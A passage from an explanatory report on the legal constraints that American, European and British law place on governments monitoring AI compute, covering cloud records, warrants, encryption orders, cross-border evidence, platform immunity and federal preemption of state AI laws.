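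The ruling would also cover a search for hidden AI chips across a city's electricity records, but it would not stop a detective from asking about one address after a credible tip. The programme's bulk searches also worked poorly. Reason reports that officers who followed up the data often found fish tanks, medical devices and cryptocurrency miners.

### Records held by a cloud company

Someone who rents chips leaves no heat or electricity record of their own, so investigators have to get records from the cloud company. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it made an exception for a week of location records held by a phone company, because such records reveal so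 much and people can hardly avoid creating them.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court widened that exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google produced anonymous records for 19 users, and the police narrowed these to three, whom Google then named. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of such location data is a search. It left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid.

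The Supreme Court also compared the location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A cloud customer's code, training data and model weights closely resemble those emails and documents, so police should expect to need a warrant for them. A bill for 1,000 chips looks more like a bank record, since the cloud company needs it to charge the customer and it reveals little about anyone's private life.

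That distinction is now less secure. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally. If the government asked a cloud company for every customer that had used 1,000 chips in a month, it would be using a pattern to find names, as the Virginia police did. The request would probably be lawful because it reveals so little. But a prosecutor with enough evidence would be wise to get a warrant, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective.

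The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public. Police can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, but they need a court order for most other usage records and a warrant for stored files. The act also forbids these companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies.

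It does not forbid them from sharing those records with other companies. Cloud companies could therefore begin pooling usage totals among themselves, as Seferis and Fist propose, if their contracts and competition law allow it. Congress would probably have to authorise a pool held by a government body.

| What investigators want | House | Warehouse | Rented cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat image | Warrant | Probably no warrant | Shows the cloud company's building, not the renter |
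| Monthly electricity total | Probably no warrant, but state law may require suspicion | The same | Shows the building's total |
| Very frequent electricity readings | Warrant, to be safe | Unsettled, but easier to justify | Unsettled, and hard to link to one renter |
| Name, payments and chip-hours | Seller's records, if any | Seller's records, if any | Subpoena or court order |
| Code, data and weights | Warrant | Warrant | Warrant |

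### Encrypted data

A warrant for a cloud customer's files may produce nothing readable, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys. All three also offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside protected hardware that the cloud company cannot see into. A government that wanted to know what a customer was training might therefore order the company to build a way to access the data. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that such an order would raise problems under the Fourth Amendment and the First, which protects free speech.

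The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons does not violate it. But a company that searches because the law orders it to may become the government's agent. Courts have considered this question in cases about child abuse images. One appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned files, because federal law requires companies to report such images but not to search for them. Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal avoided this problem for the same reason, since it would have required companies to report only the training runs they knew about.

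A duty to inspect customers' data would be different. Lu compares encryption to a locked container, whose owner clearly expects privacy. Kerr argued in 2001 that it is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives no right to stop the police from deciphering it. Lu's argument is stronger after *Chatrie*, decided the year after her article, because the Court protected files on a company's servers without considering whether they were encrypted.

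Lu's free-speech argument starts from the rule that the government cannot normally force anyone to speak. But courts let it require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. The date of a training run and the amount of computing power it used would qualify, but a company's opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers might not, because it involves judgement. The 2024 proposal came close to requiring such opinions.

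Lu also argues that an order to write decryption software would be compelled speech, since courts have treated some computer code as expression and the cloud companies have publicly promised privacy. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the question.

This is the least certain part of her case. Software that opens a lock is mostly a tool, and many of its users will never read the code. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. If every order to build a technical capability were compelled speech, that law would be open to challenge too. She is more persuasive on the narrower point that a way into every customer's data would be far too broad when only a few customers train large models.

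None of this seriously threatens monitoring that uses billing records or power readings. A cloud company's own records can suggest a job's size and type, but Heim and colleagues point out that checking what kind of data it trained on would require access to the customer's code and data. The legal limit is in almost the same place as the technical one, so regulators can assess a job's size more easily than its danger. Lu acknowledges this trade-off.

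Legal difficulties return when officials want to investigate a detector's alarm. Courts disagree on whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. An alarm from a single window of chip readings would fall far short of probable cause, because under the earlier assumptions it has about a 3% chance of being right.

### Privacy and proportionality in Europe

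European law has no third-party doctrine. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, homes and correspondence, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to the protection of personal data. A government can interfere with these rights if the measure has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Judges therefore ask whether a less intrusive measure would work, even for records that a company already holds.

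The Court of Justice of the EU applied this test in 2014, when it struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. The directive covered people with no connection to any crime. In 2020 the court allowed general retention of IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime, because these reveal less than other communications records.

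Those cases concerned communications, not computing power, but they suggest how a monitoring law should look. A duty to record only customers who rent hundreds of chips would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge, but it would be hard to defend extending that duty to a student renting one chip, who could not train a model anywhere near the threshold. Lowering the limit to catch small actors makes it harder for a government to show that the rule is proportionate.

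Much of the data collected by monitoring computing power would not be personal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, so it usually doesn't cover a firm's chip-hours, though it does cover the name of the employee who ordered them. The European Convention on Human Rights gives companies some protection against searches of their premises, but less than it gives people in their homes.

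Europe has a clearer ruling on encryption than the United States. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate for Russian law to require the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages, because this would weaken security for every user. Lu reaches nearly the same result on much less certain grounds.

### Suspects and servers elsewhere

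A city detective's authority to enter buildings normally ends at the state border. If the suspect lives in Ohio and the chips are in Texas, a Texas judge has to authorise the search and Texas officers will probably carry it out. Cloud records are easier to get, because the Stored Communications Act lets state courts issue warrants for them and large cloud companies are used to answering requests from other states.

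Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. An American provider cannot refuse just because a customer's files are in Ireland, though it may face conflicting duties under Irish law. The act also allows agreements that let foreign police send requests directly to American companies, and Britain has had one since 2022.

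EU countries gained a similar tool on 18 August 2026. A prosecutor or judge in one country can now order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The orders are for criminal cases, so they would help in a fraud investigation but not with a company that had merely failed to notify the AI Office of a large training run.

Rules against undeclared training are also hard to enforce when the suspect is abroad. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries. Fraud and computer intrusion meet that test almost everywhere, but the main compute laws impose financial penalties on developers. If a small group moved its chips to a country with no such law, an American state could do little more than sue in its own courts, and only if the group did business in that state. Even a lawsuit can be slow,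 as San Francisco found when it had difficulty serving papers on foreign nudify sites.

### Platforms, deepfakes and published weights

States also have limited power over the websites where harmful material spreads. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It does not block federal criminal law, and Congress can make exceptions. That is one reason the Take It Down Act, a federal law, can require platforms to remove intimate images when a state might struggle to do so.

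A nudify site has a weak claim to this immunity because it makes the image itself. The same reasoning probably applies to a chatbot's answers, though the Supreme Court has not decided the point. A website that only hosts model weights uploaded by others has a much stronger claim, so a state trying to stop downloads of a dangerous model might be unable to sue the host.

In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, which the judge found conflicted with their immunity under Section 230. The other restricted the distribution of such content around elections, which the judge found violated the First Amendment. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including parody and many false statements.

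Laws against fake intimate images are easier to defend in court because they protect a particular person's privacy and have little to do with political debate. The supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. Private possession is harder to punish. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images of children at home, relying on a 1969 ruling that protects private possession of obscene material. Charges over producing and sending the images remained, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal. The 1969 ruling does not protect possession of images of real children, so this limit on prosecution mainly applies to images of wholly invented ones.

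It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech. In the 1990s cryptographers persuaded courts that source code can be protected expression, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lu notes that courts have since distinguished expressive code from code that only performs a function. Weights look more like functional code, since no one can read trillions of numbers and learn an idea from them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which gives publishers a reasonable argument that publication is speech.

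In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that software for copying DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the code could do. If courts treated model weights the same way, the government could restrict their publication for a strong enough reason unrelated to the ideas in them. Courts would be more suspicious of a law requiring an independent test before release, because they dislike rules that make people get permission before they speak. Such a law would be more likely to survive if it set clear standards and short deadlines and covered only the most capable models.

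### Federal and state law in conflict

Federal opposition could defeat even a state law that respects privacy and free speech. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it objected to. States with laws on that list could also lose some federal broadband money.

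An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The law stands until Congress overrides it, a federal agency overrides it using authority from Congress, or a court blocks it. Congress has been reluctant to act, and in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The frontier AI laws in California and New York therefore still stand. The chip measures in this month's defence bill concern exports and do not deal with those laws.

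In court, the task force could argue that state AI laws place too great a burden on trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers house pigs, although most of the pork sold there comes from other states. Free speech is a more promising ground. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The court found that the reports would force companies to express opinions. xAI relied partly on free speech when it sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

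The frontier laws could be open to the same legal challenge, since a published safety framework contains judgements about risk as well as facts. An incident report is much less vulnerable to it, because it mostly describes something that happened.

| Event | What states would lose | What states and cities would keep |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order alone | No laws, but perhaps some federal money | All their existing powers |
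| A court blocks one state law | That law, or the parts the court objects to | Their criminal, consumer and nuisance laws, and other states' AI laws |
| Congress overrides state rules for frontier developers | SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audits | Prosecutions for fraud and stalking, and building, fire and power rules |
| Congress overrides state AI regulation in general | Probably deepfake and chatbot laws too, and perhaps nuisance suits against developers | General criminal law and search warrants, unless Congress says otherwise |

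The last two rows depend on how Congress words the law. The 2025 order called for officials to draft a federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. If Congress followed that outline, states would keep the permit and electricity rules that help most in finding an unknown site.

A city's powers depend on its state. San Francisco sued the nudify sites mainly under state law, so an act that covered only frontier developers would not affect its case. A broader act might invalidate some of its claims. City police would lose very little under either act, since hardly any of the crimes they investigate depend on an AI statute.

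### Britain's central powers

Britain avoids most of this conflict because Parliament can legislate for the whole country. Local police forces still handle most crimes, but the National Crime Agency and Ofcom work nationwide. A company therefore follows one set of online safety rules, and no city or county can sue it under a separate local AI law.

British authorities also have stronger powers over encrypted data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can order a company to keep the ability to remove encryption it has applied, if a senior judge approves. The company must not reveal the order. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after press reports that it had received such an order. Courts must still consider the European Convention, so *Podchasov* gives companies an argument against the broadest orders.

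In the United Kingdom, someone who refuses a lawful demand for an encryption key can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. That penalty could matter a great deal when police seize a computer with a private model on it. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and state supreme courts disagree about whether it prevents police from making a suspect reveal a passcode.

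National powers are less useful for exposing a hidden training run. The National Crime Agency can demand a decryption key only after it has found the computer, and it needs a suspected crime or another lawful ground to start looking. A national law requiring developers to declare large runs, with criminal penalties for hiding them, would give it a lawful ground to look.
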